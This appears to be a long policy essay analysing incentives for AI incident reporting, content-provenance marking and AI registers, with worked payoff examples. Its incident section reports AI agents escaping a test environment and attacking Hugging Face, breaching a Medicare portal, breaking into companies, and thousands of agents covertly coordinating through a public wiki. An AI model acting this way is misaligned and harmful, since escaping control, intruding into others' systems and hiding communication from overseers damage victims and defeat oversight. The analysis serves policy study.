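Suppose five developers have each had an incident the others could learn from. A developer that reports its incident loses 5 points in staff time and embarrassment, and the warning is worth 3 points to each of the other four. If all five report, each gains 12 points from the others' reports and loses 5 on its own, for a net gain of 7. A developer that stays silent while the other four report keeps all 12.

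Now suppose that only developers who report can read the others' reports.

| Other developers that report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence if everyone can read | Payoff from silence if only reporters can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

When everyone can read the reports, a developer always does 5 points better by staying silent than by reporting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody reports and everyone gets 0, though each would get 7 if all reported. When only reporters can read the reports, the burden of reporting is the same and reporters learn as much as before, but silent developers learn nothing from the reports. A developer then does better by reporting if at least two others do, so the tipping point, the number of other participants above which joining is better than staying out,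 lies between one and two.

This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two lasting outcomes: either all five developers report or none does. In both cases, no developer gains by changing course alone. A developer that reports alone loses 5 points, and it still loses 2 if a second one joins. If three start together, each gains 1 point immediately.

A common form helps only a little. It can make a members-only reporting club easier to start, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to report publicly. If the form cut the burden of a report from 5 points to 2, a developer would need only one partner for reporting to be worthwhile in the members-only version. If reports were open to everyone, the developer would still do 2 points better by staying silent.

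NIST plans a "community of interest" in which organisations would share lessons from AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If members can take part without reporting incidents, one that reports nothing can still learn from the others, so the incentives are the same as in the open version.

A club with stricter rules would also have trouble, and it would learn least about the worst incidents. Nobody can see an incident that a developer hides, so a member could report a trivial fault to keep its access and conceal a serious one. Suppose that reporting a very embarrassing incident would leave a developer 20 points worse off, through lost customers and lawsuits. The other four reports are worth only 12 points, so the developer would keep quiet even if it were certain to be expelled.

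Outsiders, who may be the next victims, also miss out when reports stay inside the group. If each report were worth 1 point to each of twenty hospitals, banks and small software firms, five public reports would give those outsiders 100 points in total, compared with 35 for the developers. Reports kept inside the group would give them nothing, the same as if everyone had stayed silent.

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, according to NASA's history of the reporting system that followed. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

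### What came out in 2026, and when

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. So the first report came from the victim, whose users needed to know about the break-in.

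OpenAI couldn't have reported its agents' attack until it knew about it, and by then the attack was public and other investigators might have traced it. The case shows that a developer can be the last to find out what its agents have done, but not whether OpenAI would have reported an attack that nobody else had noticed.

The Australian case involved a much longer delay. On 10 September OpenAI told the Australian government that in June one of its agents had got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days, which dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, at least 44 days after it happened, and then took another 10 to 40 days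 to tell the government.

A duty to report would have shortened the first part of the delay only if it had also pushed OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely. We can't tell from the dates whether the second part reflects reluctance or time spent checking logs and working out what the agent had touched. The EU's Code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so even 10 days would have been too long if that limit had covered the event. California's 15-day limit probably didn't cover it, since nobody appears to have been hurt.

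Anthropic and Google have also been slow to detect incidents. TechRadar reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim that learns of a break-in in the fourth month may have no evidence left to examine.

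These delays come only from incidents that eventually became public. The delay can't be measured for incidents that developers are still hiding, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is over 80. This tally comes from one person, whose firm sells security, and even an accurate tally could include only incidents that left some public trace.

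Such traces probably affect whether a developer reports. Suppose again that a developer loses 5 points by reporting an incident and 20 if it is caught hiding one. Reporting is then the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above one in four. That chance may be high when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because it leaves evidence there, but it may be close to zero when an agent tampers with its own test inside the developer's building. Developers acting from self-interest would therefore report many of the incidents that outsiders were likely to discover anyway, but few others.

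In another OpenAI incident, between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, to leave results and hints for one another. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September, a few days after Reuters broke the story, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* notes that a spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, so we can't tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after learning that the story would come out.

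OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and damage to a little-used wiki full of chatter hardly counts as serious property damage. He thinks the Code of Practice made the decision easier by stating that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said that its disclosures needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), the company promised to define standards for when and how to disclose such incidents.

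Yet OpenAI did not formally report another incident, which involved RubyGems, a library of shared software. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. A vague threshold lets developers largely decide what to report, even where reporting is compulsory. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, regards the Hugging Face attack as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

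In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their agents' break-ins, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny reported this in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

None of these cases shows what developers would do if nobody made them report, because California's law was in force throughout and the EU could impose fines from August. The UK's AI Security Institute is a closer example of voluntary reporting. In its own tests in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and projects in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute reported this publicly on 4 August, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. But the institute has no product to sell, so it had less to lose by disclosing the incidents than a developer would.

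### Why pilots report their own mistakes

After the 1974 crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then puts a selection in a database anyone can search.

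The FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Pilots with another violation in the previous five years don't qualify for this protection.

This changes the reporting game differently from the members-only rule. Suppose that protection from punishment is worth 6 points. A reporter then loses 5 points and gains 6, so reporting is a point better than silence whatever anyone else does, and the reports can stay public. But a promise not to punish is worth something only if someone can punish, as the FAA can by taking away a pilot's licence.

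NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. More flights and easier filing account for part of that growth. A clearer comparison comes from Denmark, which in 2001 passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported and kept their reports confidential. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an aviation safety network. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection alone can't explain the increase.

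The Danish law made reporting both compulsory and confidential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise treats enforcement and the reporter's anonymity as separate design choices. AI rules offer only some of this protection. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and under the EU's Code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but neither guarantees that a fine will be waived. Anonymity would also be hard to provide. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have had three thousand agents writing on a wiki, so the details of such an incident could help identify the company that reported it.

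In software, by contrast, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue gives each publicly known security flaw a number. The non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government money. Security tools use the numbers to show customers which fixes they need. People who find flaws get public credit, and software makers that join the programme can number the flaws in their own products, which gives them some control over the wording and timing of their entries.

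The catalogue grew from about 6,400 new entries in 2016 to about 14,700 in 2017, after the programme let many more organisations assign numbers. This suggests that a shortage of people to process reports had limited the catalogue, so the growth doesn't show that software makers had become more willing to admit flaws. The pressure on makers comes largely from outsiders, who can publish a flaw if the maker ignores it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that publication made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

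Outsiders can find flaws in software because they can buy a copy and examine it. They could find the wiki incident because the agents had left their messages on a public website. But when a control incident happens inside a private training run, the developer holds all the evidence. The pilots' system is the better model for those cases, since a pilot may also be the only person who knows about a mistake.

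### When no single system fails

All these arrangements depend on somebody knowing that an incident has happened. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 is written for single events caused by one faulty system. They cite the German fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose, although nobody had told the programs to collude.

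Suppose two petrol stations buy pricing programs from different developers, and each program raises its price a little whenever the other does. Neither developer sees anything wrong in its own logs, because each program is doing what it should. Since neither has an incident to report, offering them protection from punishment or access to other developers' reports wouldn't help.

The objection applies less to some of the newer forms. The OECD's form has an optional box for incidents that involve several AI systems, though it only has room for a short answer. The American definition of a control incident covers "one or more" agents, but it excludes actions that an adversary told an agent to take, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. If one company's agent tricked another's in this way, the second company could reasonably conclude that its own agent hadn't caused a control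 incident.

Better reporting forms won't help much if each company can see only its own side of an incident. Two companies could match their records if both described what their agents were supposed to do, what they did and when, but someone would first have to suspect a connection. Participants in a NIST workshop recommended common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

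Fernández Ashman and colleagues want confidential channels through which users, researchers and whistleblowers can report such failures. The OECD form already accepts reports from anyone, and because some of its questions are optional, an outsider can describe rising petrol prices without knowing whose software set them. But outsiders also have a free-riding problem. A driver who overpays by a few cents a litre has little reason to spend a week investigating, since every other driver would share the benefit.

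## Who gains from marking where content came from?

A witness with a real video of an atrocity wants everyone to be able to check it, whereas a developer that reports an incident exposes its own mistake. About fifteen years ago, the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partner, the Guardian Project, began building their own tools for recording pictures and video that others could trust, because people were dismissing so much real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that they also took the idea to big technology companies, including Apple, but were too early.

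Content provenance is information attached to an image, recording or text that shows where it came from and how it changed. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

### How a signed record works

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that follows the C2PA standard. The camera records statements about the picture, such as that it created the image and when. An AI image generator that follows the standard also records such statements, but includes that an AI system made the picture. The camera then calculates a hash of the file, a long number that works like a fingerprint. If anyone later changes the part of the file that the hash covers, even by a single pixel, recalculating the hash will give a different number.

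Next, the camera bundles the statements and the hash into a claim and signs it with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The keys alone don't reveal who owns them, so the record also includes a certificate, in which an outside organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the owner. Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website. The coalition keeps its own list of trusted authorities, which any authority can join if it meets the requirements (C2PA, 2025).

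A viewer needs only an app that supports the standard. The app recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the list. If the photographer later brightens the picture, the editing program can add a new record that names the original as its parent, so viewers can trace the picture's history.

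A valid record identifies the signer and shows that the material hasn't changed since it was signed, but, as C2PA stresses, it doesn't show that the picture is true. A photograph of a staged rescue, for example, could pass every check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that approved checking tools sometimes give contradictory results for the same file, and it advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

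To add an invisible watermark, the AI developer's software makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels that people can't see but a matching decoder can find. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, often little more than an identifying number. But it can survive when the record gets lost, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that people can then use the number to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), suggests that AI developers use both watermarks and signed records where they can.

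Viewers also need access to the right decoder. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies.

### Proving and admitting

A photographer can use a record of a picture's origin to prove that the picture is real, and she benefits if people believe her. When an AI developer uses the same kind of record to disclose that a picture is machine-made, the benefit goes mostly to viewers who might otherwise have been fooled. The person who generated the picture may even be worse off, if people scroll past content with an AI label.

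The table applies the five questions about what a rule-breaker loses. Here, breaking the rule means leaving off a mark, or failing to keep and show a mark someone else attached.

| | Does the breaker lose directly? | Even in secret? | More than complying costs? | Even the strongest and the worst? | Would the rule hold without punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | Yes, if somebody disputes a picture | Yes | For important pictures | No | Largely |
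| Camera makers | Some sales | No | For professional models, probably | No | Partly |
| AI developers | A little | Hardly | Doubtful | No | Partly |
| Platforms | Hardly | No | Doubtful | No | Poorly |
| Ordinary users | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No | Only by default |
| Deceivers | No, they gain | No | No | No | No |

Newsrooms have the best reason to comply. If a politician calls a photograph fake, a newspaper can respond by publishing the signed record of where it came from. A newspaper that skipped the signing lacks this evidence, even if nobody noticed the omission. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* describes the record as a chain of custody that could follow a clip from the camera to the viewer's screen. A famous newspaper needs the record least, because its loyal readers already believe it and its enemies may not care who signed the picture. A dishonest newsroom may prefer not to have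 its edits on record.

Camera makers can sell the feature to such customers. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). No law required Leica to add it. But a maker whose customers only take holiday photos would gain little from adding C2PA, and one that implemented it badly might not lose any sales until somebody noticed.

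### Apple's own system

The largest camera makers can also ignore the common standard. In September 2026 Apple announced a rival standard, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. The photographer switches to a special mode, in which the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the rest of the phone can process them. Apple's servers later turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign that too. The photographer can edit the ordinary photo and keep the reference image to show what the sensor captured.

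Apple (2026) objects that C2PA systems attach their records after capture, so a failure later in the editing chain could mislead viewers. It also objects that a record can tie a picture to a person or device, which may endanger a photographer in a hostile country. Apple designed its own images so that an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. Gregory, who helped write C2PA's guiding principles, considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable yet.

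Still, a record is useful only if the people who doubt the picture can read it. Apple (2026) lets other developers display reference images in apps for iPhones, iPads and Macs. At launch the feature wasn't available in China, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). A photo agency may need one procedure for iPhones and another for its other cameras. Each system has its own network effect, so splitting photographers between them weakens both.

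Apple announced that it planned to support SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for machine-made pictures, later in 2026. OpenAI already uses SynthID for images from ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *What is Reference Image, Apple's new feature to verify photos*. So three competitors have settled on Google's watermark, even though Apple and Google disagree about how to prove that a photograph is real.

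### Why an AI developer might stop marking

AI developers have some reasons of their own to mark pictures. A developer may want to recognise its own output and keep it out of its training data, or to avoid blame for a famous fake. These benefits are hard to measure and probably modest.

Suppose two companies sell image generators and have 100 paying customers each, and ten of each company's customers would prefer pictures without marks. If both companies mark their pictures, nobody has a reason to switch. If only one stops marking, it takes the other's ten customers and leads by 110 to 90. If both stop, each has 100 again. Each company therefore does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

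Unlike in the testing game, where both developers would have preferred mutual testing, the companies here are no worse off when both stop marking. All the harm falls on viewers, who have no say. If the companies also value public trust in pictures, the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but each is still tempted to stop marking. A developer whose product is meant for deception will want to leave the marks off even if every competitor uses them.

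### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people see pictures on social media, so a mark does little good unless the platform detects it and tells users. In March 2026, Indicator tested whether platforms do this. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

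IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced much of the problem to mismatched formats. Google and OpenAI put C2PA records in their files, while Meta used an older field for photo information. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not Meta's field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. Each platform missed the output of one of the three companies, which would explain the 67% if Indicator had used the three companies' tools about equally.

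Instagram seems to have had the opposite problem to LinkedIn. It read the field that Meta uses but not the C2PA records of Google and OpenAI. Meta owns Instagram and sits on C2PA's steering committee, so it must have known about the standard. IPTC recommends that AI developers mark their files both ways.

Matching formats is a coordination problem that the companies could solve cheaply, but they have been slow to do so because they lose so little from a mismatch. If a tool and an AI application use different versions of MCP, the connection may fail and customers complain. By contrast, Instagram still shows a picture when it misses the label, and people still look at it.

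Indicator's sample was small, and the result depended partly on the device used to upload each file. Every file was AI-made, so the test did not measure how platforms treat a news photographer's signed picture. It also took place before the European labelling duties began. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which covered 516 posts.

When TikTok joined its steering committee, C2PA (2026) announced that the company had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026. That total includes labels that users added themselves, and we can't turn it into a success rate without knowing how many AI-made items TikTok missed. TikTok lets users choose how much AI content they see, which gives it a commercial reason to find that content, since people who are tired of it might otherwise leave. But platforms also earn money from popular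 AI videos, and Gutelle (2026) doubts that TikTok's efforts to educate viewers will achieve much while such videos remain easy and profitable to post.

### The holiday photo and the hoax

Most people will never decide whether to sign a photograph, because their phone's maker decides for them. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a blog post from the advertising company Billo. Pixel owners comply without noticing, whereas Apple's system works only if the photographer switches modes first, which few people will do for everyday photos. The default setting therefore matters more than the five questions for ordinary users, as it did for busy programmers using MCP's development kits.

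A record can also cause trouble for its owner. Root.cz's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes someone who photographs a concert in poor light and the next morning finds an "AI info" label under the picture. Phones routinely combine several exposures and remove noise, which a platform may count as AI. The user has done nothing wrong and would have been better off with no record. Billo, which has an interest in the subject, claims that AI labels reduce engagement while "human" labels don't.

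Deceivers won't admit that their pictures are machine-made, since the deception depends on people not knowing. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated content in 24% of the misleading posts it sampled on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. More than 83% of these AI posts had no label, though some of the people who posted them may have been fooled themselves. Deceivers also benefit when honest photographers leave their pictures unsigned, because genuine photographs are then easier to dismiss as fake.

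### What the law requires

Several governments have stopped relying on voluntary labels. The dates below are those in force or scheduled as of December 2026, and California's are the ones its legislature set in 2025.

| Law | Who has to act | From |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and people who post AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of new AI systems, and professional users who publish deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
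| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August | 2 December 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large providers of AI image, video and audio generators | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of new cameras and phones | 1 January 2028 |

Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless somebody has properly reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover and says purely personal use is exempt. The grace period for older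 systems has now ended, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (William Fry, 2026).

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a standard way to comply. It has one section on marking, for providers, and another on visible labels, for professional users. Signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies must show that their own methods satisfy the law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that news organisations that sign can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption for reviewed text.

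By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 95 signatories for the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The list didn't include xAI, Midjourney, TikTok's parent ByteDance, or Adobe, even though Adobe helped start C2PA. The list doesn't show which companies mark their output, because Article 50 also binds companies that haven't signed.

China's rules cover more of the chain. AI services must put a visible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden one in the file. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn their users. Billo reports that in April 2026 the Chinese regulator warned three ByteDance services about missing labels. If that is right, at least one large company failed to comply even with a regulator watching it.

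From January 2027, California's law will require platforms to show users whether a file has a provenance record and will bar platforms from knowingly removing one. From 2028, it will require makers of new cameras and phones to let owners sign what they record.

These laws concentrate on marking AI content, which self-interest doesn't reliably lead companies to do. The EU requires companies to mark machine-made pictures but doesn't require anybody to sign real ones. Some companies might mark AI content without a law. OpenAI and Google were doing so months before Article 50 applied, although they knew that it was coming. WITNESS, Leica and Apple all worked on proving authenticity without a legal duty. California does have a rule for cameras, which suggests that its legislators didn't expect the market to put signing into every ordinary device.

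A law that requires marking can also suit developers that are willing to mark their content. In the example of the two image generators, each company could mark safely if it knew that the other had to. Developers would still prefer one set of rules to several. When Meta signed the European code, Reinisch (2026) warned in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that a growing array of labels would overwhelm people and complicate compliance. Google has expressed a similar worry.

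David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator its audit confirmed that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. He has a stake in this view. It seems fair to Instagram, but it is too harsh on LinkedIn, which caught everything from two of the three developers.

### When a missing mark means something

The main objection to provenance records is that most real pictures don't have them. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes, a missing record therefore doesn't establish where a picture came from. Old photographs have no record, and neither do photographs from cheap phones or those whose records a platform removed.

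Viewers learn very little from a missing camera record until almost every real picture has one. Suppose 1,000 pictures of the flood are circulating, 900 real and 100 AI-made fakes, and none of the fakes has a camera record. If no real picture has one either, a random picture has a 10% chance of being fake. If half the real pictures have records, the chance that a picture without one is fake rises only to 18% (100 out of 550). That chance is 53% when 90% of real pictures have records, and 92% when 99% do.

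Supporters can reply that signing has a tipping point. If picture editors reject unsigned pictures once these are more likely to be fake than real, the tipping point in the example comes when more than 800 of the 900 real pictures are signed. The remaining photographers then have to sign to sell their work. Before that point, they lose little by leaving their pictures unsigned.

More fakes would strengthen the incentive to sign. If 400 of the 1,000 pictures were fake, editors would begin to reject unsigned ones after only 200 of the 600 real pictures had records. Platforms could still remove that incentive by dropping records before they reach viewers. If every camera signed but platforms dropped half the records, only 18% of the pictures that reached viewers without records would be fake, as in the original example.

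Unlike camera signatures, AI labels from honest developers make the remaining unmarked fakes easier to believe. Suppose no camera signs anything, but 80 of the 100 fakes come from AI tools that mark their output. The other 20 circulate among 900 real pictures, so an unmarked picture has about a 2% chance of being fake, down from 10% without labels. Viewers who know this will reasonably trust unmarked pictures more, including the 20 fakes that are most likely to come from people trying to fool them. The labels still help viewers recognise the other 80.

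If a photo agency gives all its photographers cameras that sign their pictures, and keeps the records on its own computers, it can treat a missing record as suspicious from the first day, even if nobody else signs. Outsiders may suffer as a result. For example, editors may refuse to buy footage of a flood that a villager filmed on an old phone, even if no other footage exists. Young and colleagues want the industry to work on how to keep people from discrediting genuine pictures that have no record.

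## Can a register give AI developers something worth complying for?

Being on a register doesn't improve a developer's AI model, but it can still be worthwhile because customers, regulators and other governments may treat listed developers better than unlisted ones. Similarly, a photo agency that rejects unsigned pictures gives photographers a reason to sign, even though an unsigned picture looks just as good.

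### Who has to move

An entry in the radio register gives an operator priority. Suppose a satellite has used a frequency since 2024, and in 2027 another operator wants to use it from a nearby position in orbit. To avoid interference, one of them has to change frequency, reduce its power or move, at a cost of $4 million. The operator whose claim was recognised later has to pay. Priority is therefore worth $4 million here, and it would be worth more if no other frequency or position were available to the newcomer.

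Even a country with no satellites can profit from priority. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed sixteen orbital positions. It settled for six after established operators objected, then rented positions to foreign companies.

Two companies can release chatbots on the same day, and each will work as well as it would alone. The company that registered first might want protection from losing customers to the other, but that loss is competition, not interference. A government could reserve the market for whoever registered first, much as a patent does for an inventor, but it would then have to stop everyone else from selling, and customers would have less choice.

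An AI register has no natural priority to award among models, but it can award permission to sell, a qualification that customers trust, or a name that nobody else may use. It can also award a place in a queue for something scarce, such as electricity or qualified evaluators' time.

### What four registers offer

Government registers so far mostly offer permission or a qualification, or simply record that a company has done its duty.

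| Register | Who must enter | What they disclose | What entry brings | If they stay out | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, training data, content controls | Permission to offer the service | Suspension or blocking | 1,245 services and 955 apps by 31 October 2026 |
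| EU database | Providers of most high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Who provides the system, its purpose and how it works | Fulfils a legal duty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for providers | No practical duty until 2 December 2027 |
| New York's register | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Fulfils a legal duty | $1,000 a day | Deadline 1 January 2027 |
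| California's register | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law | Qualifications, services, procedures | Right to sell those audits | Ban on selling them from 1 January 2029 | Not yet open |

The Chinese figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). A company that trains or adapts its own model goes through a full filing with the national regulator, while a company whose app only calls a model that has already completed a filing registers with the local authority. Local registration is lighter and normally avoids a review of how the developer trained the underlying model, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market.

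A completed filing therefore helps other companies too, because app-makers that use a developer's filed model avoid most of the paperwork. Between the end of June and the end of October 2026, full filings on the register grew by 26% from 988, and app registrations grew by 60% from 598. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), these totals don't equal the number of models or companies.

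Apps must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number. Customers can then see whether an app has gone through the process, which gives its maker a small benefit beyond avoiding punishment. But the state chooses the conditions for permission. In China these include respect for "core socialist values" as well as security and data protection, so the number of entries in the register doesn't measure safety.

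The EU database is meant mainly for the public. The provider of a system that screens job applicants, for example, would have to enter a description of what the system is for, what information it uses and how it works before selling it. A careful customer might prefer a system with a clear entry. Otherwise the provider gains little beyond compliance, and the entry gives competitors some information about its product.

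New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The register covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year. These developers have to disclose little to register. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires a privately held developer to list its offices, three contact people and everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Registration doesn't require any information about what its models can do. Separate parts of the law require safety frameworks and incident reports, with much larger penalties.

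The daily penalty for staying off the register comes to $365,000 a year, which a developer would hardly notice, since it is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. The state may also take other action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson wouldn't say what it would be, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Large companies will probably register anyway, because the form is easy and openly defying the state would look bad.

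The New York law does give registered developers one reason to help enforce it by reporting companies that stay out. Those registered share the cost of running the scheme, so a missing company may leave the others with larger bills. If ten developers shared $10 million equally and two stayed out, the remaining eight would each pay $1.25 million instead of $1 million. This incentive still depends on the state collecting the money.

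California's register will list auditors, not developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework". According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each auditor will receive a unique number that it must show in advertisements. Auditors must also avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can remove them for misconduct. The register was originally due to open by January 2029. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sped up the work, and key parts are now due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

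The number will be worth having only if somebody wants to buy an audit, and neither of California's new audit laws requires developers to buy one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points to a different reason to buy one. If a person sues a developer over harm from its model, a qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If an audit cut a developer's chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit from 10% to 7%, it would be worth $600,000 to the developer, minus its cost. This benefit still depends on an enforcer, because a court has to be willing to award damages.

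Another difficulty is that the developer chooses its auditor. If two registered auditors charge the same and one is easier to please, a developer interested only in its legal defence will pick that one. The independence rules forbid an auditor from having a stake in its client, but the auditor will still want to be hired again.

### Telling agents apart

An AI agent that books flights or pays bills deals with other people's computers, which must be able to identify it. If a customer authorises an agent called "Maple Travel" to spend $500, and another company's agent has the same name, the bank may let the wrong agent spend the money. Both companies would get complaints even if both were honest, so having a unique name matters in much the same way as having sole use of a radio channel.

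Each company could give its agents unique identifiers by using long random numbers, which would practically never coincide, so nobody would need to be first. Being first becomes valuable for short names that people recognise, because only one company can have "Maple Travel" in any one directory. A register could award such names to the first applicant, but it would need a way to deal with speculators and impostors. It would also have to link each name to a cryptographic key, like the one a camera uses to sign a photograph, because otherwise any agent could claim to be Maple Travel.

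An identifier that others recognize has direct value to an agent, because a bank may refuse payments from an agent without one. The agent then loses the transaction at once, whether or not a regulator ever hears about it. In this respect, the loss resembles the one from breaking MCP's rule about tool names.

A shop, however, loses sales if it turns unidentified agents away too early. Suppose it gets 100 orders a day from agents. Honest agents place 95 of them, each worth $1 in profit, and fraudulent agents place the other five, each costing the shop $10. If none of the agents has an identifier, accepting all the orders earns $45 a day, so the shop accepts them. Once more than 45 of the honest agents have identifiers, the orders without them lose money overall, so the shop does better to refuse them, just as picture editors would with unsigned photographs. The shop never reaches that point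 if fraudsters can easily get identifiers too.

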